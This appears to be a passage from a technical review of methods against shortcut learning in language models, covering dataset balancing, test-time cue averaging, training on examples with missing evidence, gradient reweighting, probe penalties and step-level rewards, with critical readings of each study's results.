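The network could exploit the fixed order. Each step always referred to the result of the previous one, so the network never had to look up which variable was meant. When the steps were shuffled, it could no longer rely on this and learned a worse pattern. Pan and colleagues write in their survey that the number-chaining shortcut works with a fixed order and collapses when the order is random, but in the experiments, the networks trained on random orders were the ones that used it.

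The training data also contained many counterexamples to the shortcut. Each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so about 68% of five-step problems contained at least one such step. The network still failed to learn the right method, presumably because looking up variables and calculating with them was too hard to do in one pass. Even when counterexamples penalize a shortcut, a network may be unable to learn the correct method.

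Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in large models when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems dropped from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the steps subtracted a variable, and it did better on nine-step problems that had no such steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the test doesn't apply to models that can write out their steps.

### Balancing the cues in language inference

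Balancing can be effective when the cue is known. Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite SNLI premises so that each hypothesis also appeared with a second label, and a phrase such as "nobody is" went with a contradiction only half the time. He then trained ELECTRA-Small further in two ways. The first used only the 29,262 original and rewritten pairs. The second, dynamic balanced sampling, added an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, with a new random selection for each pass over the data.

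| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Both versions of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Original and rewritten pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Dynamic balanced sampling | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data reduced the loss that came with the gain from 5.3 points to 1.0. Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. A shortage of neutral labels may explain part of it. Neutral pairs make up a third of SNLI. To balance the cues, he rewrote neutral pairs into entailments and contradictions but never the reverse, so only a sixth of the original and rewritten pairs were neutral. A model trained on those alone could learn to predict neutral too rarely. Adding ordinary pairs partly restores the neutral share, to a quarter.

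The experiment also lacks a version that mixes in the same ordinary pairs on every pass, so it doesn't show that drawing new ones matters. The test pairs came from the same rewriting procedure and contained phrases that the training had targeted, so the gain may be smaller for cues that nobody has identified.

### Correcting for a cue after training

Instead of balancing the training data, one can remove a known cue's influence when the model answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, compared the two approaches. Their method creates a version of the question for each value of the cue, asks the model about every version and averages its answers:

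prediction = w₁ × p(question with cue value 1) + w₂ × p(question with cue value 2) + …

In one task, a model reads a biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. The cue is gender, because 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Suppose the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 73% likely. A model that has learned the training data perfectly will give "paralegal" a probability of 98% if the subject is a woman and 12% if the subject is a man. The weights w on these two predictions add up to 1. With equal weights, the average is 55% whether the subject is a woman or a man, so gender no longer affects the result.

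As a side effect, equal weights pull the probability in the example away from the correct 73% and towards the middle. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights still rank the biographies correctly, from least to most likely to be a paralegal. To get the probabilities right as well, the weights must reflect how common each version would be in the training data. They estimate this from the probability that the model gives to each version's text, and use equal weights instead if automatic checks suggest that the estimate is unreliable.

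In the other task, the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the cue is an opinion at the end, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The opinion accompanied 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones in training. The test reversed the pattern in both tasks. The researchers fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, either on all the text or only on the answers. The scores in the table are the chance that a model correctly ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

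| Task and training | Cue left in place | Averaged over versions | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, answers only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, all text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answers only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

With the cue left in place, the models followed it so closely that they did far worse than guessing on the mathematics task. Both remedies largely corrected this. Balanced training clearly outperformed averaging in only one of the four settings, though its probabilities were also more accurate in both answers-only settings. Averaging requires no labelled data or retraining, but each question takes two or three queries instead of one.

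Both remedies work only if someone knows the cue in advance. Averaging also requires that the cue can be changed without changing the right answer. That is possible with gender or a stray opinion, but not with a supporting fact. If a prompt leaves out Dana's employer, adding one turns an unsupported case into a supported one, so averaging over such versions would hide the gap.

### Sampling by performance

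A fixed balance is not the only option. Liu, Li and Zheng (2026), in *RuleReasoner*, adjusted the proportions during reinforcement fine-tuning on eight groups of rule-based problems. After every batch, they updated a running average of the model's reward on each group, then set the group's share of the next batch in proportion to

exp((1 − average reward) / τ) + ε

The constant τ controls how strongly the sampling favours weak groups, and ε keeps strong groups from disappearing from the batch. With τ at 0.5 and ε close to zero, a group with an average reward of 0.5 gets about 69% of a two-group batch, and a group with 0.9 gets 31%. The researchers also shuffled the rules in each problem to stop the model memorising their order. Their 8-billion-parameter model outscored OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, by about 10 points on three unfamiliar sets of problems. That comparison tests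 the data, the reinforcement training and the sampling together, so it doesn't show how much the sampling contributed.

Sampling by reward would do little by itself to prevent rule overfitting. If every training example of the employer rule includes the facts that support it, a model can earn the full reward by applying the rule without checking those facts. The formula would then reduce the rule's share of the training data, as if the model had mastered it.

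### The argument that balancing can't succeed

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing either leaves some misleading correlations in place or removes what a model is supposed to learn. They start with four training phrases for judging whether a review is positive:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
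| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise pairs of words, and one that has learned "very good" as a sign of praise will misjudge "not very good". Removing this shortcut requires balancing the pairs too, but the same problem then arises with groups of three.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example shows that balancing can go too far. The label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each combination again with the opposite label, which makes the function impossible to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. They leave open whether there is a level of balancing between too little and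 too much, and whether any procedure could find it.

For a rule with known conditions, we can say roughly where balancing should stop. It should remove correlations between the answer and only some of the conditions, while keeping the correlation with all of them together. Suppose a dataset has 500 cases that state both Dana's employer and the company's location, 500 that state only the location, and 500 that state only the employer, and the answer is "yes" only when both facts are stated. Half the cases that state the employer then have the answer "yes", as do half of those that state the location. Neither fact alone predicts the answer, but the two together still do. Balancing the pair as well would require cases where both facts hold but the answer is labeled "no", and those labels would be false.

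Even this dataset has unbalanced labels, since "no" is the right answer two-thirds of the time. The designer has to choose between balancing the facts and balancing the labels, because every supported case contains both facts. Balancing each fact therefore requires one case that lacks the employer and one that lacks the location for every supported case. A model that always answers "no" scores 66.7%, as does one that checks only the employer.

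Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable even if it were achievable. People usually leave things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with whatever is normally true, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. If the training data contained as many unhappy recipients as happy ones, a model would lose this sensible default. The employer rule is also a reasonable guide to where someone lives. But a default is only a guess, and a model shouldn't state it as a conclusion. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that a model should preferably abstain or ask for more information. They tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. The model chose "positive" with 99.99% confidence, though it had no way to abstain because the only labels were "positive" and "negative".

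Schwartz and Stanovsky's evidence that balancing has failed in practice is weaker. They describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out questions that current models find easy, and larger models then solve the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge filtered in this way, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. They take such results as a sign that larger models exploit subtler correlations. But the larger models may instead have been better at the task, and the rise in scores is consistent with both explanations. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some misleading correlations and improves generalisation, but they object to relying on it to remove all of them.

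### When imbalance helps

A more surprising objection is that balanced data gave the worst results in some experiments. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes very small transformers trained from scratch to tell whether the sum of five numbers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even, regardless of the other four. Chou and Hoang varied how often the cue agreed with the right answer in training, then tested the networks on 2,048 lists where it was always wrong. They counted a run as successful if the network got every list right at any checkpoint. Each figure is the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

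| Network | Cue right 50% of the time (balanced) | Cue right 70% | Cue right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A one-layer network trained with a strong cue still relied on it after 15,000 passes over the data, getting nearly every list right when the cue was right and nearly every list wrong when the cue was wrong. Two-layer networks also learned the cue first, but many later learned the sum.

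Chou and Hoang attribute this to what they call shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the cue, the 90% of examples that agree with it produce almost no error, and the remaining 10% dominate the training signal. A network that uses only the cue settles at 90% confidence, so its error is 0.9 on each exception and 0.1 on each example that agrees with the cue, a ratio of 9 to 1. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the trapped networks with one head and averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks.

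This imbalance in the training signal isn't enough by itself, since the trapped networks had it too and learned nothing from it. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the sum while the first layer still holds the cue. They did not intervene on the networks to test this account, so they claim only that their measurements are consistent with it.

Another explanation is that learning the cue helped the networks learn the sum. In random lists of numbers, the largest number and the sum are both odd or both even about half the time. The balanced condition was therefore ordinary data with no useful cue, and the two-layer networks failed on it because they could not learn the sum, not because they had learned a shortcut. To use the cue, a network has to learn which numbers are odd, which it also needs to know to work out the sum. Results from a related task fit this explanation.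 There, the label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the cue was the remainder of the first number, which matches the label by chance a third of the time. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 90% of runs when the cue matched half the time and in 93% when it matched only 15% of the time, but never when it matched at the chance level. A cue that is wrong more often than chance still carries information about remainders. These results also fit Chou and Hoang's account, because they expect a departure from chance in either direction to help.

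An easier version of the first task, with numbers from 0 to 10, limits the result further, because the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all 10 runs on balanced data. Balance evidently does no harm when a network can learn the rule without help. A second layer doesn't always help either. When the label was the remainder after division by 3 and the cue came from the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%.

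Success could also be temporary. When the cue was right 90% of the time and training used stronger weight decay, a setting that pushes a network's parameters towards zero, 21 of 30 runs reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of those 21 later went back to following the cue. Without a test set in which the cue is always wrong, someone training the model wouldn't know when to stop.

### Which result applies to fine-tuning

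The study by Matton and colleagues seems to contradict these experiments. Their models had billions of parameters and far more than two layers, yet they got stuck relying on a cue that was right about 95% of the time, and balanced data largely corrected this. Two differences between the settings probably explain the discrepancy. Pretraining had already taught the models a good deal about solutions and occupations, so they didn't need a cue as an intermediate step in learning. Their fine-tuning also lasted six passes over the data instead of 15,000, which left little time for a slow recovery from a shortcut.

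The evidence for imbalanced data comes from small networks trained from scratch for a long time, on a task they could not learn from balanced data. Fine-tuning a language model on rules is much closer to the setting of Matton and colleagues, so balancing a cue should help if the designers know the cue, the model can learn the task from the balanced data, and no other cue works nearly as well. The shuffled arithmetic problems did not meet the second condition, and SimpleLogic did not meet the third.

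Neither side tested data like the plain Chain-of-Knowledge answers, where every use of a rule comes with its facts. In Chou and Hoang's experiments, even the most unbalanced data for the odd-or-even task had exceptions to the cue in 10% of examples, and the networks learned the sum from those exceptions. A dataset with 900 uses of one rule and 100 of another has no exceptions to the shortcut of ignoring the facts if all 1,000 uses come with their facts. No amount of further training on that dataset would correct the shortcut.

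## Training on missing evidence

Training only on complete examples doesn't teach a model to check for missing facts, however evenly the dataset balances its rules. The most direct remedy is to pair each supported example with a near-copy that lacks one fact and is labeled "unknown". In the closest thing to a direct test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on such copies answered about 7% of the questions that lacked evidence, while the same model trained only on complete examples answered all of them.

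Other researchers keep the same training examples and change how a model learns from them. These methods can work against a shortcut that the training data sometimes contradicts. If the shortcut is to ignore a fact that is present in every example, the methods also need examples in which that fact is missing.

### What each near-copy rules out

Take the question "Does Dana live in Leeds?" under the open-world convention, and suppose again that the employer rule has no exceptions.

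| Text | Answer | A wrong function that this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Dana works for Veltro. Veltro is in Leeds. | Yes | Always "unknown" |
| Veltro is in Leeds. | Unknown | "Yes" if Veltro is in Leeds |
| Dana works for Veltro. | Unknown | "Yes" if Dana works for Veltro |
| Omar works for Veltro. Veltro is in Leeds. | Unknown | "Yes" if the text has two sentences |
| Dana works for Veltro. Corvane is in Leeds. | Unknown | "Yes" if Dana has an employer and any company is in Leeds |

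Eight functions fit the supported example. Adding the copy without Dana's employer cuts them to four, and adding the copy without the company's location cuts them to two. One of these is the right rule, and the other also outputs "yes" when both facts are missing, which would be a strange rule for a model to learn.

The last two rows replace a fact instead of deleting it, because a model might otherwise judge a text by its length alone, as *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) warns. But a replacement can create a new cue. If Omar appears only in unsupported examples, a model can abstain whenever it sees his name, so some supported examples should also mention him. Another option is to leave the original text unchanged and ask where Omar lives.

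Edits can also leave traces. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports this in models that read scanned microscope slides. Removing a finding from an image introduced unrelated visual differences, and training only on pairs of original and edited images appeared to strengthen the shortcut. Pairs of real images worked better. A language model that rewrites only the unsupported examples could leave a similar trace in their wording.

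### Making sure that the fact is missing

Confirming that a necessary fact is missing is easy in a generated logic puzzle but harder in ordinary text, which may support a conclusion in several places. If someone deletes "Dana works for Veltro" but a later sentence mentions her desk at Veltro's office, the text still contains evidence of her employer. Labeling her employer "unknown" is then wrong, and training on that label teaches the model to ignore good evidence.

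*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes this problem in fact-checking data, where annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim but not all of it. To find the rest, the paper uses three language models and accepts the sentences that most of them pick. This requires extra labelling, and evidence that at least two of the models miss remains unmarked.

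For word problems, *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) automates the whole procedure. A program deletes a random sentence that contains a digit and isn't the question, then asks a language model whether the problem is still solvable. If the answer is no, the problem becomes a missing-fact example. Automation makes it practical to build large datasets, such as the 120,000 incomplete problems that Tong and colleagues generated for reinforcement training. But the digit rule never removes a condition stated only in words, such as that two people share the cost equally.

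### The FLD×2 corpus

Morishita and colleagues built FLD×2 partly to teach models when a conclusion doesn't follow. A program generates each problem from random statements. The model reads a list of facts and a hypothesis, then writes a proof and one of three equally common labels: proved, disproved or unknown. When the label is "unknown", the proof is "None."

The lists also contain up to 20 distractors, which are statements that the proof doesn't need. Earlier corpora used random ones, while FLD×2 uses near misses of the real premises:

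| Real premise | Near miss |
|---|---|
| F and G | F |
| If F, then H | If F and G, then H |

A near miss doesn't make a problem unanswerable by itself, because the real premise may still be on the list. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate step in the original generator, which creates "unknown" problems by dropping some of the facts that a proof starts from. If it drops "F and G" but leaves "F", the result is the kind of near-copy needed for the employer example.

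For FLD×2, the researchers trained Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 problems, in a single pass of 390 updates. Only the proof and label counted towards the loss. The average score on existing logic tests rose from 42.8 to 52.2 for the smaller model and from 57.4 to 66.1 for the larger one. They also trained the smaller model on versions of the corpus that each lacked one feature. These are four of the five:

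| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Logic | Language inference | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 65.4 | 39.6 | 60.7 |
| Full FLD×2 | 52.2 | 70.7 | 43.2 | 61.5 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 71.1 | 43.1 | 59.3 |
| Two deduction rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 | 69.5 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.5 | 69.6 | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words | 52.2 | 70.0 | 43.1 | 59.4 |

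Removing the distractors lowered the logic score by 2.3 points, more than any other change did and about a quarter of the total gain. The language inference score rose slightly. But this version had no distractors of any kind, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the near misses. It also seems to have kept the "unknown" problems, since the original generator makes those separately. If so, a third of its training problems still lacked necessary facts, and the comparison can't show what those problems contributed.

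Another comparison suggests that near misses added little to these scores. Training on the older FLD corpus, which has random distractors, brought the two models to 51.6 and 65.7 on logic, within about half a point of their scores with FLD×2. FLD×2 also has a larger vocabulary, more rules and more varied wording, so near misses can explain only part of that small difference, unless the other changes lowered the scores.

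All the reduced versions, including the one not shown in the table, lost about 2 points on other tasks (last column), whichever feature they lacked. This suggests that the full run also differed from them in some other way.

The benchmark averages don't show how often the models drew unsupported conclusions, but the researchers give one example of a corrected error. Before training, the larger model read that Vivian is confused and Rhett is lazy, and concluded that Rhett was confused. After training, it answered "neutral". On the reading test by Rajpurkar and colleagues, where about half the questions are unanswerable, training raised that model's score from 38.5 to 40.1. If the score is the percentage of correct replies, the trained model must still have answered at least about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, because abstaining on all of them would alone have earned roughly 50.

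Later synthetic corpora haven't filled this gap. Training on *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which combines logic with arithmetic, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on FOLIO, a logic test in natural English, by 10.2 points, but that score again measures only accuracy. Vompa and Tammet's comparison of small transformers trained with and without incomplete partners remains the better-controlled test on logic problems.

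### Teaching a model when to start answering

The study that comes closest to reporting both measures uses questions in ordinary language. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, gave each training question four levels of evidence. For Dana, they might look like this:

| Level | Text | Target |
|---|---|---|
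| 0 | Veltro makes bicycles. | Abstain |
| 1 | Dana works for Veltro. | Abstain |
| 2 | Dana works for Veltro. Veltro is in Leeds. | Leeds |
| 3 | Dana works for Veltro. Veltro is in Leeds. Veltro makes bicycles. | Leeds |

The training compares the model's preference for the answer and for abstaining at each level:

s = log p(answer) − log p(abstain)

A positive s means that the model prefers to answer. On top of the usual loss, an extra term penalises the model unless s changes sign between levels 1 and 2:

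flip loss = max(0, m + s₁) + max(0, m − s₂)

The margin m sets how clear the change must be. If m is 1, s₁ is 0.5 and s₂ is 2, the loss is 1.5, all of it because the model's score for answering at level 1 is too high. Other terms penalize the model for losing confidence when extra text is added and for abstaining on ordinary answerable questions.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They compared their method with training on levels 2 and 3 alone, and with a token-level method that used all four levels without the flip loss but factored in the probability of abstaining when generating text.

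| Training | Abstains at levels 0 and 1 | Prefers to answer at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete examples only | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Token-level abstention | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| With the flip loss | 93.4% | 83.3% |

A model trained only on complete examples never abstained, as the argument about rule overfitting predicts. However, the comparisons include only fine-tuned models, so they don't show how often the model abstained before fine-tuning. Some answers may also have come from memory.

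Most of the benefit evidently came from the incomplete examples rather than the flip loss, since the token-level method abstained nearly as well and answered better. On separate unanswerable questions, the token-level method gave unsupported answers 10.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the flip-loss method. On ordinary answerable questions, their F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer, were 0.590 and 0.584 respectively. Training on complete examples alone gave the highest F1, but the text didn't support 24.8% of that model's answers, compared with about 8% for the other two.

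A third approach taught the model to judge whole questions as "sure" or "unsure", but the model was too cautious and preferred to answer at level 2 only 57.0% of the time.

### Weighting examples by their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to find the examples that teach a shortcut while training is under way. Their method, Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training, compares each example's gradient with the average gradient on a small validation set in which the shortcut doesn't determine the answers. With the constants from their experiments, the calculation is:

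A = cosine of the angle between the two gradients

R = answer tokens' share of the example's total gradient size

ShortcutScore = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3 × ShortcutScore)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.7, so it counts 12% as much as an example with a score of zero. The premise is that a useful example moves the parameters in a similar direction to the validation set and teaches the reasoning as well as the answer.

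The method also alters the update itself, which Cao and colleagues call gradient surgery. If A is below 0.3, it subtracts the part of the example's gradient g that lies along the validation gradient v:

g′ = g − ((g · v) / |v|²) v

If R is above 0.5, the contribution of the answer tokens is halved. The subtraction makes sense when A is negative, because training on the example would then make validation performance worse. But when A is between 0 and 0.3, the formula removes the part of the gradient that would have helped.

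The researchers tested a 4-layer transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three invented tasks. In one, the model must predict whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. The training data follow the shortcut in 70% of examples and the true rule in 30%. The table shows averages over the three tasks for four of the eleven baselines, each half of the method, and the full method.

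| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Group DRO (focuses on the worst group; needs shortcut labels) | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Influence filtering (removes examples judged harmful) | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| Data filtering (removes examples the model finds easy) | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
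| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

These gains are large, but the evidence for them is weak. In the study's sensitivity analysis, the same combination of settings for reweighting, surgery and answer suppression scores 87.6% in one case and 74.2% in another, and the study doesn't explain the difference. If "following the shortcut" means that the label for 6 + 1 was "at least 10", many training labels were wrong, and the 500 validation examples supplied correct ones. A baseline trained directly on those 500 examples would have shown how much the gradients added.

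Every input also contained all the information the model needed, so the experiment measures accuracy but not whether the model draws unsupported conclusions. To work against rule overfitting, the validation set would have to include examples with missing evidence, because complete examples push a model towards the shortcut as well as the real rule. The answer-token penalty could even make the problem worse by giving little weight to the examples that teach the model to check for evidence. If the target for an incomplete question is just "unknown", R is 1 and the example's weight is at most 22%.

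### Separating the shortcut inside the model

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, works on a model's internal activations instead. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from those activations. Singh trains one probe for the task label, with weights w_c, and one for the shortcut, with weights w_s, then measures how far they point in the same direction:

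overlap = |w_c · w_s| / (|w_c| |w_s|)

An overlap of 0 means that the model stores the two properties in unrelated directions, and 1 means that the directions coincide. Training then adds a penalty for correlation between the activations along the two directions:

loss = task loss + 0.1 × penalty

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data where the shortcut was present, or agreed with the label, in 99% of examples. In film reviews, negative examples were in capitals, or each review began with a speaker number that matched its label. In language inference, the shortcut was the share of the hypothesis's words that also appeared in the premise. The comparison includes Just Train Twice, which trains a model, finds its mistakes on the training data and trains again with those examples counting five times as much. These are accuracies on tests where the shortcut was absent or uninformative:

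| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Probe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 67.9% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 62.7% | 71.2% |
| Speaker number | Llama | 86.0% | 88.1% | 85.8% |
| Speaker number | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 81.6% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 81.6% | 91.3% |

Singh says the penalty failed on speaker numbers because the probes were already almost at right angles, so it had nothing to separate. The four gains, across two models and two tasks, are all exactly 10.0 points, and both losses are exactly 0.2. The study doesn't comment on this pattern. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, so the size of the effect needs an independent replication.

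Just Train Twice had a different problem, because its second round depends on mistakes from the first. On the reviews in capitals, Llama made only 7 mistakes on 10,000 training examples, which left almost nothing to learn from. If every rule example included its supporting facts, a model that ignored those facts would make no mistakes in training.

The probe penalty would have a related problem. Using it against rule overfitting would require one probe for "this looks like a use of the employer rule" and another for "all the facts are present". If every employer question in the data is complete, the two properties have the same labels, so the data can't distinguish the probes. Singh trained the probes on a separate balanced set of examples. For missing facts, that set would have to include employer questions with facts missing, and the designer would have to know which shortcut to look for.

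### Checking the steps

In reinforcement training, a developer can reward each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that answer-only rewards favour shortcuts and that checking steps filters them out. Their argument relies on three assumptions:

1. On the training data, the shortcut predicts the reward so well that the real reasoning adds nothing. On other data, it doesn't.
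2. The shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning.
3. A model that uses the shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps.

Given the first two, a model can earn the full reward with the shortcut and will tend to find it first. More data of the same kind won't help. If the shortcut works on a share η of the kinds of problem in a wider test, and the average loss on the others is at least δ, then

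average loss ≥ (1 − η) × δ

This limit doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Under the third assumption, a step-by-step reward penalizes the shortcut, because its steps fail the check even when its answer is right. The researchers add that the checker needn't be perfect, as long as it misses different errors than the model does.

Fully supported training data meet the first assumption. The second is less certain for a pretrained model, which may already be able to check for evidence. The third is the weakest for rule overfitting. With complete examples, a model can write "Dana works for Veltro, and Veltro is in Leeds" and pass every check, whether it looked for those facts in the text or completed a familiar pattern. Pattern completion becomes visible only when a fact is missing and the model invents it. Even then, a checker has to compare each step with the text, because the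 argument is still consistent if the conclusion follows from the invented employer.

Chen and colleagues tested changed rules rather than missing facts. They had a language model rewrite 472 competition problems with new rules, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, usual rules | Accuracy, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
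| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models trained with step rewards were clearly better at using the changed rules. But the study doesn't describe the step checker or the training data, so it's unclear whether those models' training had already included changed rules. It also doesn't report the models' scores before this training. Pretraining teaches the usual order of operations, and the gap may have existed before training with either reward.

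Vompa and Tammet's results are less encouraging, since penalising unsupported steps barely improved their models. But those models were tiny and had already learned from incomplete problems and written proofs, so there may have been little left to correct.

### What the remedies cost

The methods require different things in advance, and most of the studies report only accuracy.

| Study | Reports an unsupported-conclusion rate? | What the method requires |
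|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Nearly: counts any unsupported answer | Reliable labels for incomplete texts |
| Morishita and colleagues (FLD×2) | No | A problem generator and protection against forgetting |
| Cao and colleagues | No | Validation examples that contradict the shortcut, and about 2.5 times the computing time |
| Singh | No | A known shortcut and labelled examples of it |
| Chen and colleagues | No | A checker for every step |

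Forgetting can cancel the gains from training on synthetic logic. Morishita and colleagues used Recall Adam, an optimiser that keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on an older corpus, its average over all benchmarks rose from 47.9 to 48.1 with Recall Adam but fell to 43.5 without it. In the run without it, the score on MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, fell only from 65.3 to 64.9, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard, with written reasoning and no examples in the prompt, fell from 36.5 to 6.3. The researchers suggest that invented facts had displaced real ones, but the model seems to have kept most of its facts and lost much of its ability to reason in writing outside the format of the corpus.

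The other main drawback is needless abstention, which can be roughly estimated for the two methods that Sato and colleagues compared most closely. Suppose each model receives 1,000 questions without enough evidence and 1,000 with just enough, and responds at the rates in their test. Compared with token-level abstention, the flip loss prevents 9 unsupported answers but adds 97 abstentions on questions that the text could have answered. The flip loss is therefore the better choice only if an unsupported answer does at least 11 times as much harm as a needless "unknown".
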